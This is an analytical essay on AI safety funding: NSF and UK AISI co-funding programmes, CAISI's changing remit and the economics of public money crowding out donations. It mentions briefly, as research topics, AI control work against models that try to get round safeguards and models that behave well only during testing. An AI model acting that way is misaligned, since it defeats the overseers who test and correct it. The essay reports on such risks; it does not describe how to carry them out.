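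NSF selected a second group of researchers in 2024. The grant holders met in Philadelphia in February 2025 at a workshop organised by Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania. According to the resulting *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most of them came from control theory, formal methods or the study of computer-controlled physical systems, so the organisers invited specialists in language models and machine learning theory to broaden the discussion. The participants agreed on a list of open problems, such as how to define safety precisely when it depends on context. They did not evaluate what the $20m had achieved, and it was early to do so because the projects could run for up to four years.

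The donors' $5m was additional if it paid for work that would not otherwise have happened, which depends on what NSF would have done without the donors.

| What NSF would have spent on the programme alone | Safety funding added by the $5m gift |
|---|---|
| $20m | None |
| $15m | $5m |
| Nothing | $20m |

When donors talk about leverage, they usually mean the case in the last row. Even in that case, NSF's $15m would have come from a research budget that pays for other computer science, so the gift would have redirected public money rather than added to it. The leverage also looks smaller to a donor who cares mainly about generative AI. In the first round, two elevenths of the projects were on that subject. If the same share of the $20m went to it, the total was about $3.6m, less than the donors gave. Methods for making robots safe could also prove useful for language models, which would make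 the gift worth more to such a donor.

NSF has since archived the call, though it funds safety research through other programmes. This example is not encouraging for the idea that public agencies will continue what donors help to start.

### AISI's Alignment Project

The Alignment Project uses the same arrangement, with more partners and a government in the lead. AISI launched it in July 2025 with over £15m. In February 2026 it announced a further £12m and the first 60 grants, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and then had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals.

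The partners have published only a few of their contributions.

| Partner | Contribution | Form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6m | Grant |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5m | Computing credits |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | Up to C$1m | Grants for Canadian research |
| Anthropic | Not stated | Computing |
| British government, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences, the Australian institute and others | Not stated | Mixed |

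The Amazon figure comes from the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and the Canadian figure comes from CIFAR. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* mentions Anthropic's computing but does not give its value. Officials have not said whether the £27m total includes the credits. The February press release put the total at over £27m, but two weeks later a minister's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), put it at "up to £27m". The ratio of public to private money therefore cannot be calculated.

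OpenAI makes an unusually specific claim about what its money added. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it says its grant did not affect the selection process and let AISI fund more projects that reviewers had already approved. This is plausible because AISI had a shortlist of 101 projects, and OpenAI's £5.6m pays for roughly 12 at an average grant of at most about £450,000. The additional projects were probably somewhat weaker than the average, if AISI ranked them sensibly.

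A grant can add money to a programme without adding money to the field. OpenAI might otherwise have spent its grant on its own safety research, in which case the grant moved work from the company to independent researchers. Schmidt Sciences (2025) had already awarded more than $10m to 27 projects through its own safety programme when it joined the Alignment Project. If it paid its share by making fewer grants of its own, total philanthropic spending on safety stayed the same. Pooling the money could still have been useful, because reviewing 800 applications once costs less than having each funder run its own review.

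AISI's choice of recipients offers some support for the view that public and private money work well together, though it is too soon for research results. AISI funded established safety groups such as LawZero, the nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It also funded the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris to study incentives and oversight for AI systems, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford to make model training more predictable. Grants like the last two bring in people who were not working on AI safety, so they add to the supply of researchers instead of bidding up the pay of those already in the field.

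Continuity is a weakness here too. In February AISI promised to open applications for a second round in the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Grant holders whose money runs out will need another funder, and for many that will be a donor.

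Co-funding can also increase private donations indirectly, because many groups cap the share of their budget that comes from Good Ventures. If the cap is half, a group that receives £200,000 from AISI could accept another £200,000 from Good Ventures. Public money would then bring in donations even if nobody at Good Ventures had changed their mind about the group.

### Company support is not philanthropy

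OpenAI and Anthropic's offer of up to £200m in model credits for Britain's new biosecurity laboratory is better treated as commercial support than as leverage on an even larger scale. If running the models cost a fifth of the list price, for example, the companies would spend £40m, and less if the laboratory did not use all the credits. They also gain a government customer whose staff are used to their products and whose software is built to work with them. The same applies to Amazon's computing credits for the Alignment Project.

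The credits may be very useful to the laboratory, which would otherwise have to buy access. But they are little evidence of how philanthropists respond to public spending, and a donor could not redirect them to anything else.

### People and methods for public bodies

Donors have had a more direct influence on how governments test AI. Coefficient Giving funded Cybench, a set of cyber security problems developed by Percy Liang at Stanford, and LAB-Bench, which tests knowledge and skills useful in biology laboratories. It says national AI safety institutes have adopted tests of this kind. Coefficient also funded Redwood Research's early work on AI control, which looks for safeguards that hold even if a model tries to get round them. AISI now has researchers working on AI control too. Methods are easy to share because a public body can use them without the donor having to stop its own work.

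Training programmes supply some of the staff. BlueDot Impact, which Coefficient supports, has trained more than 4,500 people through online courses, including some who now work at AISI. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced ones, reports that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security, some in the US government. A funder looking for other donors picked these successes, and many of those people might have found the same jobs without the training.

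The potential gain is large because the government pays the salary. Suppose a donor spends $50,000 training someone who then works at CAISI for three years. The Institute for Progress estimates that each technical employee costs $350,000 a year, so the government would spend $1.05m on that person's work. If the training makes the work 10% more valuable than what another hire would have done, the gain is $105,000, about twice the donation. If the post would otherwise have stayed empty for a year, the donor has helped put $350,000 of public money to use. But if an equally good candidate was available, the training has added nothing at CAISI.

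People also move from government to donor-funded organisations. Donors who help governments hire experts can also afford to hire them back. Geoffrey Irving, for example, was AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began and now leads Resolution, which has $160m from Coefficient.

Critics worry that donors gain influence over policy by training and paying the people who advise on it. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that this steered lawmakers towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as biased algorithms, and that the rules the network favoured could protect leading AI companies from competition. Horizon replied that it does not give its fellows a policy agenda and that they work for the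 offices that host them. Supporters of such fellowships say that Congress has few technical staff and would otherwise depend more on company lobbyists.

Horizon's reply answers the suspicion that donors instruct fellows. It is less convincing about selection, because a donor that chooses which kinds of expertise to fund can change the advice a government hears without instructing anybody. The Alignment Project has a milder version of the problem. Of its seven advisory board members, Bengio and Zico Kolter have received research support from Schmidt Sciences, and Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood, one of Coefficient's largest grantees. In a field this small, a board with no such ties would probably exclude many of the best-qualified people. Publishing who funds each adviser would at least let others judge the advice, and having several funders would make each one less important.

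### A foundation for NIST

The EPIC Act, a bill in Congress, would give donors a formal way to support CAISI by creating a nonprofit foundation that could accept money for NIST from philanthropies and companies. According to the Institute for Progress, the foundation could pay for fellowships and ambitious public-private partnerships that are hard for a government agency to run. The institute does not expect the foundation to replace appropriations, which CAISI would still need for its core work, and it calls the bill's passage uncertain. An earlier version did not pass in the previous Congress, and the current one will lapse in early January unless it becomes law first.

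The National Institutes of Health (NIH) already has such a foundation. In 2018 NIH shut down a $100m trial of the health effects of moderate drinking after finding that its staff had sought money for the trial from alcohol companies, which were paying through the foundation. A NIST foundation could face a similar conflict if AI developers paid for fellows at CAISI, which tests their models. One safeguard, based on the NSF programme, would be to let funders support a broad subject but keep them out of decisions about particular projects. This would be harder at CAISI because only a handful of companies make the models it tests.

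### What an advocacy campaign could be worth

The largest claims for leverage come from advocacy, because a successful campaign can bring in many times its cost. Suppose donors spend $2m on a campaign to raise CAISI's budget from $10m to $100m a year, and suppose that it increases the chance of success by five percentage points. If the larger budget would last three years, the expected gain is

0.05 × $90m × 3 = $13.5m.

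That is almost seven dollars of public money for each dollar donated. But a donor may value public money less than her own, because CAISI will spend some of it on work she would not have chosen. If she values each public dollar at 30 cents of her own money, the gain falls to about $4m, or two dollars for each dollar donated.

The sum still looks good, but small changes to the assumptions can reverse it.

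| Assumptions | Expected public money | Value to the donor at 0.3 | Value per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five points, three years | $13.5m | $4.1m | 2.0 |
| Ten points, three years | $27m | $8.1m | 4.1 |
| One point, three years | $2.7m | $0.8m | 0.4 |
| Five points, one year | $4.5m | $1.4m | 0.7 |
| Five points, three years, half taken from other safety work | $6.8m | $2.0m | 1.0 |

At 0.3, the campaign must raise the chance of success by about 2.5 points to break even. Nobody can measure an effect that small. Even to reliably detect a rise from 25% to 30%, a researcher would need to compare roughly 1,250 campaigns that had the extra money with 1,250 that didn't, and Congress passes only one set of spending bills a year. The five points are therefore a guess, and campaigners who are raising money have an incentive to guess high. A campaign could also lower the chance of success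 if it made a budget that both parties support look partisan.

The value of a campaign for public funding depends on which funding one counts. MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* describes how the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation organised a letter asking for more money for NIST, signed by two dozen organisations, universities and companies. The following year's bill raised NIST's funding from $1.16bn to $1.85bn. If the letter deserved even 1% of the credit for that increase, it was worth $6.9m. But CAISI's share stayed at $10m, so the bill added nothing for AI safety narrowly defined. MacKenzie does not claim that the letter caused the increase, and Congress had many other reasons for it, including members' own local projects.

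The expected gain also depends on the kind of bill. The $100m figure comes from a draft authorization, so even if the campaign succeeded, Congress would still have to appropriate the money. If Congress appropriated the full amount only half the time, the expected gain would fall by half.

US tax law further limits who can pay for such a campaign. A private foundation such as Good Ventures faces a heavy tax on any grant it earmarks for lobbying, which includes asking legislators to support a spending bill. It can instead give general support to a public charity, which can lobby within its own limit. Most charities can choose a fixed scale that lets them spend 20% of the first $500,000 of their annual budget on lobbying, falling in steps to 5% of anything above $1.5m, up to a total of $1m a year. A charity with a budget of $5m could spend $400,000, and even the largest charity using this scale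 could not run the $2m campaign alone in one year.

Social welfare organisations, or 501(c)(4)s, can lobby without such a ceiling, but their donors get no charitable tax deduction. That makes individuals a more natural source of money for these campaigns than foundations. Charities can also publish balanced research on what an agency needs without it counting as lobbying, provided they do not urge readers to contact legislators. Who gives can matter as much as how much they give. Coefficient Giving notes that right-of-centre policy groups benefit from having recognisably right-of-centre funders, and that some conservative groups doing useful work on AI may not suit Good Ventures, so a different donor could achieve more with the same $2m.

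## The view that donors will still be needed

US law bars federal agencies from spending their appropriations on campaigns to pressure Congress. CAISI therefore could not fund such a campaign to increase its own budget, however cost-effective. People who think donors will still be needed see this as one example of how public money funds different work from private money. They add that a government can redirect or withdraw its funding, so they think donors would still matter even if public budgets grew to many times their present size.

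When Founders Pledge urged philanthropists to make up for weak government action, it recommended donating to four groups. It chose only one, FAR.AI, for technical safety research. It chose the other three, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Institute for Law and AI and the Effective Institutions Project, for work on resilience, government capacity and coordination between the main players. A government could pay a consultant for some of that work, but it would then be choosing its own adviser.

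The two halves of the argument are independent, because a government might fund everything that donors fund and then stop, or reliably fund only a narrow range of work for decades.

### Who pays for which work

The table rates how much of donors' current work governments could take over if they had plenty of money but still faced legal and political limits. "High" means more than two-thirds, "medium" means one-third to two-thirds, and "low" means less than one-third. The ratings are rough judgements, since few funders sort their grants this way.

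| Work | Who pays now | Could public money replace donations? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | AI companies, AISI, CAISI, donors | High | Governments may keep results secret |
| Alignment research | AI companies, donors, AISI, ARIA | High | Ministers' priorities |
| Interpretability | AI companies, donors, NSF | High | None in law |
| Training of researchers | Donors, universities, research councils | Medium | Slow programmes that favour residents |
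| Policy advocacy | Donors, companies | Low | Rules against lobbying with public money |
| Criticism of governments and companies | Donors, commercial news outlets | Low | Political self-interest |
| International dialogue | Governments (official), donors (unofficial) | Medium | Diplomacy, limits on work with China |
| AI welfare | Donors, a few companies | Low | Little public demand |

Model testing is the easiest donor-funded work to replace because government staff already do it, but what they look for depends on their remit. CAISI concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It may not cover harder-to-demonstrate dangers that worry some donors, such as a model that behaves well only during testing. Testing methods are also immature.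 In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor points out that a test which checks only whether an AI agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way. Governments could pay to improve such tests, but somebody outside government would still need to check the results.

Governments can legally fund alignment research and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Both resemble the basic science that governments have funded for decades. Donors' funding for training researchers is somewhat harder to replace. Research councils pay for doctorates, but donors support short courses and fellowships for people changing careers and can recruit from any country.

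Legal restrictions limit the use of government grants for advocacy. Federal rules prevent American grant recipients from charging lobbying costs to their grants, and British government grants also exclude paid lobbying. These restrictions make sense because a government that could fund campaigns would be tempted to fund its own supporters. A group can still take public money for research and use donations to lobby, so as public funding grows, it may need more private money for the lobbying that grants can't cover.

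A government can fund its own critics. The US Government Accountability Office and Britain's National Audit Office do this work with public money, and they answer to the legislature, not to ministers. But they mainly examine how the government spends money and runs its programmes, and seldom whether an AI company's safety claims are true. Legislators can also struggle to get answers. According to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026), the Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, had not formally replied to any of Zoe Lofgren's oversight requests in nearly two years. Lofgren's party was in the minority and could not force it to reply. Some scrutiny needs neither government money nor donors. The Wall Street Journal, which is funded by subscriptions and advertising, reported some of the most important facts about CAISI's troubles.

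Governments have to pay for official talks with each other. NIST records that the American institute ran joint tests with its British counterpart and belonged to an international network of such bodies. The value of unofficial meetings, however, depends on people being able to speak without committing their governments. Nonprofits run several, including the International Dialogues on AI Safety between Western and Chinese scientists. American public money is particularly hard to use for work with China. Since 2011, Congress's spending laws have included a clause, the Wolf Amendment, that restricts bilateral work by NASA and the White House science office with Chinese institutions.

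AI welfare covers research on digital minds and on how people should treat them. Utah and Idaho have passed laws denying AI legal personhood, which suggests little political enthusiasm for the field, although neither law forbids research. Political attitudes could change. In 2021 the British government paid researchers at the London School of Economics to review whether crabs and octopuses can suffer, and then extended its animal sentience law to them. Ministers might order a similar review of AI, but probably only after others had made the question respectable.

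Coefficient's commitments for 2025 give a rough idea of the amounts involved. They total $351m, including $157m for technical research. If governments could replace 80% of the technical grants and 30% of the rest, they could take over about $184m, leaving $167m, or almost half. If they could replace 60% of the rest, $109m would remain. Even under this more generous assumption, unlimited public money would leave nearly a third of the largest donor's work uncovered.

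Projects that governments cannot support are not necessarily worth funding privately. Some may be useless, and advocacy would have diminishing returns if every donor moved to it at once.

### How CAISI changed on the same budget

CAISI's appropriation has stayed at $10m a year since fiscal 2024, but its name, leaders and freedom to publish have changed. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its original tasks included assessing AI risks and publishing safety benchmarks, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

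In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and CIO Dive quoted his promise that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The centre would help industry write voluntary standards, run unclassified tests for national security risks and look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models.

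Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, thought it had moved away from long-term risks and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. Two sources told Transformer in 2026 that the centre was still testing advanced models as it had under Biden, which supports MacKenzie's view of the staff's work. Carvao was more accurate about the politics, as events the following year showed.

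In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI. The White House removed him four days later. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that it did so after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over about a week later. In May the centre took down an announcement that it would test models with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company.

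Then, in June, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carried the Wall Street Journal's report, said the halt was to last while the administration carried out a new executive order. In it, President Trump had told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber security agency CISA to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. Some officials objected that CAISI already did this work.

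The halt was not complete. In July, CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and published its main findings. That month it also worked with UK AISI on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers another Chinese model. But Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that the centre had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the administration's AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to study both and publish as appropriate. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that the centre no longer published any research.

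Fall resigned in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The same article noted that CAISI was not among the named participants in Gold Eagle, a new White House programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities. Fall was the third testing chief to leave in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The head of NIST became acting director, and the post still had no permanent holder in November. CAISI got its latest name, CAISSI, after Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", an order described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

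In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that political appointees could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. The former officials spoke anonymously, but an earlier account supports them. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed an October report in which The Information cited a White House official on a plan to move three of the centre's senior people to the White House.

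These events are good evidence that a government can redirect safety work quickly, and a donor watching only the budget would have missed them. If $4m of the $10m paid for published tests that donors would otherwise have funded, the substitution rate was 0.4. Once the centre stops publishing those tests, outside researchers can no longer use them, and the rate falls towards zero even though Congress has not cut the budget. The events are weaker evidence that governments withdraw money, because Congress has kept paying and members of both parties want to pay more.

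### The administration's case

The White House describes its changes as coordination. Its spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that many agencies were carrying out the president's AI agenda and "working closely together". The official quoted by The Information said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made it necessary to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decisions. A Commerce official said in the same report that Lutnick himself had invited Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, six months earlier to help manage the centre.

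There is also a reasonable security argument for limiting publication, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into computer networks could help criminals do the same. In a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, accepted the need to involve the NSA but asked them to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible. He argued that open findings help companies and outside researchers test models themselves. Budd belongs to the president's party, so partisan hostility is an unlikely motive.

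Some people told the Associated Press that moving closer to the president could also bring the centre more influence and money. Kratsios could plausibly advocate for it, as he has already told Congress that the centre needs more resources. But Congress decides the centre's funding, and the House committee has offered little more than half of what the White House requested for 2027. If the centre came to look like part of the president's staff, it could lose support among Democrats, who are about to control both chambers.

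More influence would have some value even without more money. In June, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's most advanced models. Officials had briefed Fall on the models' abilities, and his centre seems to have tested one of them, but Transformer found that the centre's evaluations had little effect on the decision. Officials closer to the president might have been listened to. But they would also be easier to overrule in private, and outsiders would be less likely to find out.

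The arrangements may change again soon. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, Trump has set up a Super Intelligence Force under his intelligence director, Jay Clayton, and given it 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI. The group could recommend that the security agencies handle testing, or that the centre be given a clearer job.

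### Britain's narrower institute

Britain also dropped the word "safety" in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He told it to concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Donors who cared about discrimination by algorithms lost a possible public partner that day, while those who cared about catastrophic risks lost very little. Five months later AISI opened the Alignment Project, and in July 2026 it was still publishing cyber test results, including for GLM-5.2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The similar name changes in the UK and the US are therefore poor evidence of how the institutions went on to behave.

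AISI's stability still depends on ministers. No Act of Parliament sets out its duties, so a new technology secretary could redirect it without a vote, as Kyle did. Transformer argues that putting CAISI into law would protect it from this kind of interference and help it recruit. It probably would, since a president cannot abolish a body that Congress has established simply by issuing a decree. A law is less certain to protect CAISI's day-to-day work. NSF has had a founding law since 1950, yet House Science Committee Democrats (2026) accuse NSF of failing to spend money that Congress appropriated while the White House science office found funds for its own programme. Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office says in *Lofgren, Whitesides Demand Transparency on OSTP Initiative Funded with NSF Money* (2026) that Kratsios avoided questions about this at a hearing. The accusation comes from political opponents,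 but it points to a limit on what a statute can guarantee.

The government can fund testing without keeping the results secret. American regulators crash-test cars, publish the data and use it to set national standards. Congress could require CAISI to publish its findings too, except for details that would help attackers.

### What only governments can do

The government can restrict access to an AI company's models, which donors cannot do. In June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lutnick lifted the restrictions nearly three weeks later, saying that Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns. A nonprofit with the same concerns could only publish them or try to persuade the company. But MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five senators called the administration's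 approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warned that it could push customers towards Chinese models. Donors could fund legal research on a better procedure, but they could not enforce it.

Governments also know things that outside testers do not. Intelligence agencies may know which groups are trying to build a weapon and where they are stuck, and can judge whether a model would solve that problem, while a donor-funded laboratory has to guess. But outsiders often cannot check classified work. Under Trump's order, the head of the NSA decides when to share the agency's assessments with developers and researchers.

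Governments' advantage in access to unreleased models is smaller than it looks. Trump's order only asks companies to submit models for testing up to 30 days before they release them to other partners, and American law does not require companies to act on CAISI's findings. The EU's AI law gives its AI Office stronger powers, including the right to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. Private evaluators get early access by agreement, and the Associated Press notes that AI companies can restrict that access or stop using the evaluators. A government may be better able to insist on access, if only because companies know it could legislate.

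Donors are usually faster than governments, though it depends on the task. UK AISI took about seven months from launching the Alignment Project to announcing its first 60 grants, and a private funder with a small staff can decide much faster. But government testers can be quick too. Kimi K3 came out on July 16, and UK AISI and CAISI released their first findings on it before July 27, the planned date for the open release of its weights. Public bodies seem to be slow mainly when they have to hire people or run a competition for grants.

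Pay is a harder problem to solve. A donor-funded group can offer a researcher more than the civil service does, even if it cannot match an AI company. Donors cannot top up the salaries of CAISI's staff, because federal law generally bars officials from accepting outside pay for their government work. Donors can fund outside experts to work alongside the centre, but those experts may lack the security clearance that the most sensitive tests require.

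### Why donors may be no safer

Donors also withdraw funding, and there are few of them. The FTX Future Fund lasted nine months, and Good Ventures left several fields in 2024 for reasons unrelated to how much other funders were giving. A research group that loses its grant has less recourse than an agency that loses its budget, because it can't appeal to members of Congress and has no right to know why the donor changed its mind.

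Public budgets can also run longer than private grants. Britain has planned AISI's funding through March 2030, whereas Coefficient's large grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI cover two and three years, respectively. DSIT can still move AISI's money elsewhere, but the plan gives the institute a basis for hiring permanent staff. American agencies have less of this security, since CAISI needs a new appropriation every year.

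Donor-funded critics have interests of their own. Transformer has covered CAISI's troubles in detail and argues for a larger and better-protected centre. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds many of the groups that would benefit from stronger public oversight, and the article credits an idea to Coefficient's head of public policy. Transformer discloses the connection, and much of its account agrees with the Wall Street Journal's. It would be harder for Transformer to investigate Coefficient itself. Groups that receive money from Anthropic's founders and staff may find it similarly hard to criticise Anthropic, so a group that is independent of government may still depend on the industry.

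One government can serve as a backup for another. After CAISI lost its freedom to publish, Britain's AISI kept reporting. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on their new models listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI, although CAISI may have passed on findings that the companies left out. Researchers anywhere could read AISI's reports without a donor paying for a replacement. This backup depends on at least one capable government being willing to publish, and Britain cannot investigate American agencies or lobby Congress.

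A mixture of funders may be an individual organisation's most useful protection against losing its budget. If each funder has a 20% chance of withdrawing next year, a group with one funder has a 20% chance of losing everything. With two equal funders who decide independently, that chance falls to 4%, though the group has a 32% chance of losing half its budget. The average loss is 20% of the budget either way, but a group that loses half its money can usually survive long enough to look for more. A government and a foundation are a better combination than two foundations that take advice from the same people, because they are less likely to withdraw at the same time. Groups that lobby or criticise ministers cannot easily use a government as the second funder, so they need another donor.

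## What studies of other causes have found about crowding out

Nobody has measured how government spending on AI safety affects donations to it. A researcher would have to compare similar groups that received different amounts of public money for reasons unrelated to the quality or urgency of their work. Governments have funded AI safety on a significant scale for only about three years, and a single donor provides more than half of the private money, so there is little to compare. Economists who study other causes can use data on thousands of charities and decades of tax returns.

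Records of AI grants also lack detail. Graff Zivin estimated how much American philanthropies gave to ten critical technologies, including AI, by searching for keywords in the purpose statements in their tax returns. Each statement is less than a sentence long. He found only about $130m for 2010 to 2020 and warned that the true figure was probably higher. Separating AI safety grants from other AI grants would be even harder.

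Crowding out is hard to measure mainly because the same alarming news can raise both public budgets and donations. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) compared government grants and donations at more than 8,000 American charities. Before any correction for this problem, each extra dollar of grants was associated with about 2.5 cents more in donations, too little to distinguish from zero. After they corrected for events that raise both, such as natural disasters, they found that each dollar of grants reduced donations by about 76 cents.

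AISI's Alignment Project could provide a small test of crowding out in AI safety. A researcher could compare later donations to shortlisted applicants who narrowly won with donations to those who narrowly lost. AISI would have to release its reviewers' scores, and with only about 40 losing applicants, the comparison would detect only very large effects. It also wouldn't measure how donors react to testing by AISI's own staff, which takes up most of the institute's budget.

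### Experiments and real donations

Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers pooled earlier estimates of crowding out in a meta-analysis, *Government support and charitable donations* (2017). About two-thirds of the estimates pointed to crowding out and one-third to crowding in. The results depended heavily on the method. In experiments, each extra dollar of government support reduced donations by 64 cents on average, while in studies of real donations it was associated with an average increase of 6 cents.

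*Crowding-out or crowding-in*, by de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, reports a fairly precise experimental average, with a 95% confidence interval of 58 to 70 cents. Andreoni ran one of the best-known of these experiments in 1993. Students in small groups each divided tokens between themselves and a fund that benefited the whole group. In one version, Andreoni first moved two tokens per player into the fund as a tax. Players who cared only about the outcome would have contributed two tokens fewer. The students cut their contributions by about 1.4 tokens on average, or roughly 70% of the tax.

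Other experiments use a simpler game, in which one player decides how much money to give another. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* describes a version in which the giver starts with $18 and the recipient with $2, or the giver starts with $15 and the recipient with $5, as if a tax had moved $3 from one to the other. Someone who would give $5 out of the $18 should give $2 out of the $15, because the recipient ends up with $7 either way. People gave less when the recipient started with more, but the reduction was smaller than $3.

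In 2005 Eckel, Grossman and Johnston showed that crowding out depends heavily on whether people notice the tax. When they told participants that the recipient's starting money came from a tax on them, crowding out was almost complete. When they presented the same starting sums without mentioning a tax, crowding out almost disappeared.

Studies of real donations find so little crowding out partly because most donors know little about how much public money a charity receives. They can hardly react to it, though they may when somebody tells them. In his doctoral thesis on Dutch and international giving, *Philanthropy in the welfare state*, De Wit found that telling people about actual cuts at a particular organisation could increase the number of donors by about 20%. Highly educated people and people whom charities often ask for money were more likely to make up for cuts.

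Part of the difference is probably bias, because many studies of real donations don't fully correct for events that raise public and private money together. If ordinary donors hold steady because they don't know what others are funding, their behaviour is a poor guide to Coefficient's, since Coefficient employs people to find this out. If the studies are biased, crowding out is greater across all causes than the average estimate of 6 cents.

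Studies designed to remove more of the bias still disagree. IZA World of Labor describes one of American state lotteries between 1989 and 2009, which found that private contributions to education fell by 8% when a state devoted lottery revenue to schools. Another study, of poor relief in nineteenth-century Britain, found that charities had higher incomes in counties that spent more on relief. To rule out the possibility that charity affected relief, the study used each county's distance from London to predict relief spending, since counties near the capital paid more to keep labourers from leaving. But counties near London may also have had richer donors, which could explain the charities' higher incomes.

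In de Wit and Bekkers' meta-analysis, studies of subsidies to charities were less likely to find crowding out than studies of direct government spending. Most public money for AI safety is direct spending, but it may crowd out fewer donations than the direct spending in these studies, which is often on welfare services that serve the same people as charities do. A classified test at CAISI, for example, has no close substitute among the projects that donors fund.

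De Wit and colleagues conclude that looking for a single crowding-out effect makes little sense, because the relationship between government funding and private donations varies so much with the circumstances. Average effects are therefore less useful for AI safety than evidence on how crowding out happens.

### Giving less and asking less

Donations can fall after a charity receives government money because donors decide to give less or because the charity stops asking. The first studies did not separate the two. In a 1989 study of American public radio stations, Kingma found that an extra $10,000 of government support reduced a station's donations by about $1,350. Public radio is a useful comparison because people can listen whether or not they pay, much as any developer can use published safety research. But a popular station may attract both more donations and more grants, which would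 hide some of the crowding out. When Payne corrected for this kind of bias in a 1998 study of American charities, her estimate of the fall in donations rose from about zero to about 50% of the government funding.

In a 2003 study, Payne and Andreoni followed 233 arts organisations and 534 social service organisations over 14 years to see how the charities themselves responded to grants. A $1,000 grant led the arts organisations to spend $265 less on fundraising and the social service organisations $54 less.

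In their 2011 study, Andreoni and Payne combined the two effects, using tax returns from 1985 to 2002. To isolate the effect of grants, they used how long a state's members of Congress had served. Seniority can affect how much federal money reaches local charities, but few people consider it when deciding how much to donate. To isolate the effect of fundraising, they used each charity's debts and the cost of its premises, reasoning that managers try harder to raise money when bills go up. The table applies their main estimates to a grant of $1,000.

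| Effect of a $1,000 government grant | Change |
|---|---|
| Charity's spending on fundraising | −$141 |
| Donations lost because the charity asks less | −$798 |
| Donations gained because donors respond to the grant | +$41 |
| Total change in donations | −$757 |
| Charity's net gain, including savings on fundraising | +$384 |

The donors did not reduce their giving in this estimate. The charities gave up donations worth more than five times what they saved on fundraising, which seems wasteful. Andreoni and Payne suggest that managers see fundraising as a necessary evil and stop once they meet their annual target. Watchdogs that rate charities also penalise those with high fundraising costs.

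The finding that most of the fall in donations comes from reduced fundraising is better supported than the 76% figure, because it holds in almost every version of the analysis. The margin of error on the 76% figure runs from about 18% to more than 130%, and the estimate changes with the kinds of charity in the sample. It falls to 55% when charities concerned with crime and the law are left out, and rises to 126% when environmental charities are added. The political variables also predict grants only weakly, and in an unexpected direction, since charities received less in states with more senior Democrats.

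Meer and Tajali, in *Charitable Giving Responses to Education Budgets*, used data from DonorsChoose, a website where American teachers ask the public to pay for classroom supplies. Larger school budgets reduced donations, but only by a small amount compared with the change in spending. The whole effect came from teachers posting fewer requests.

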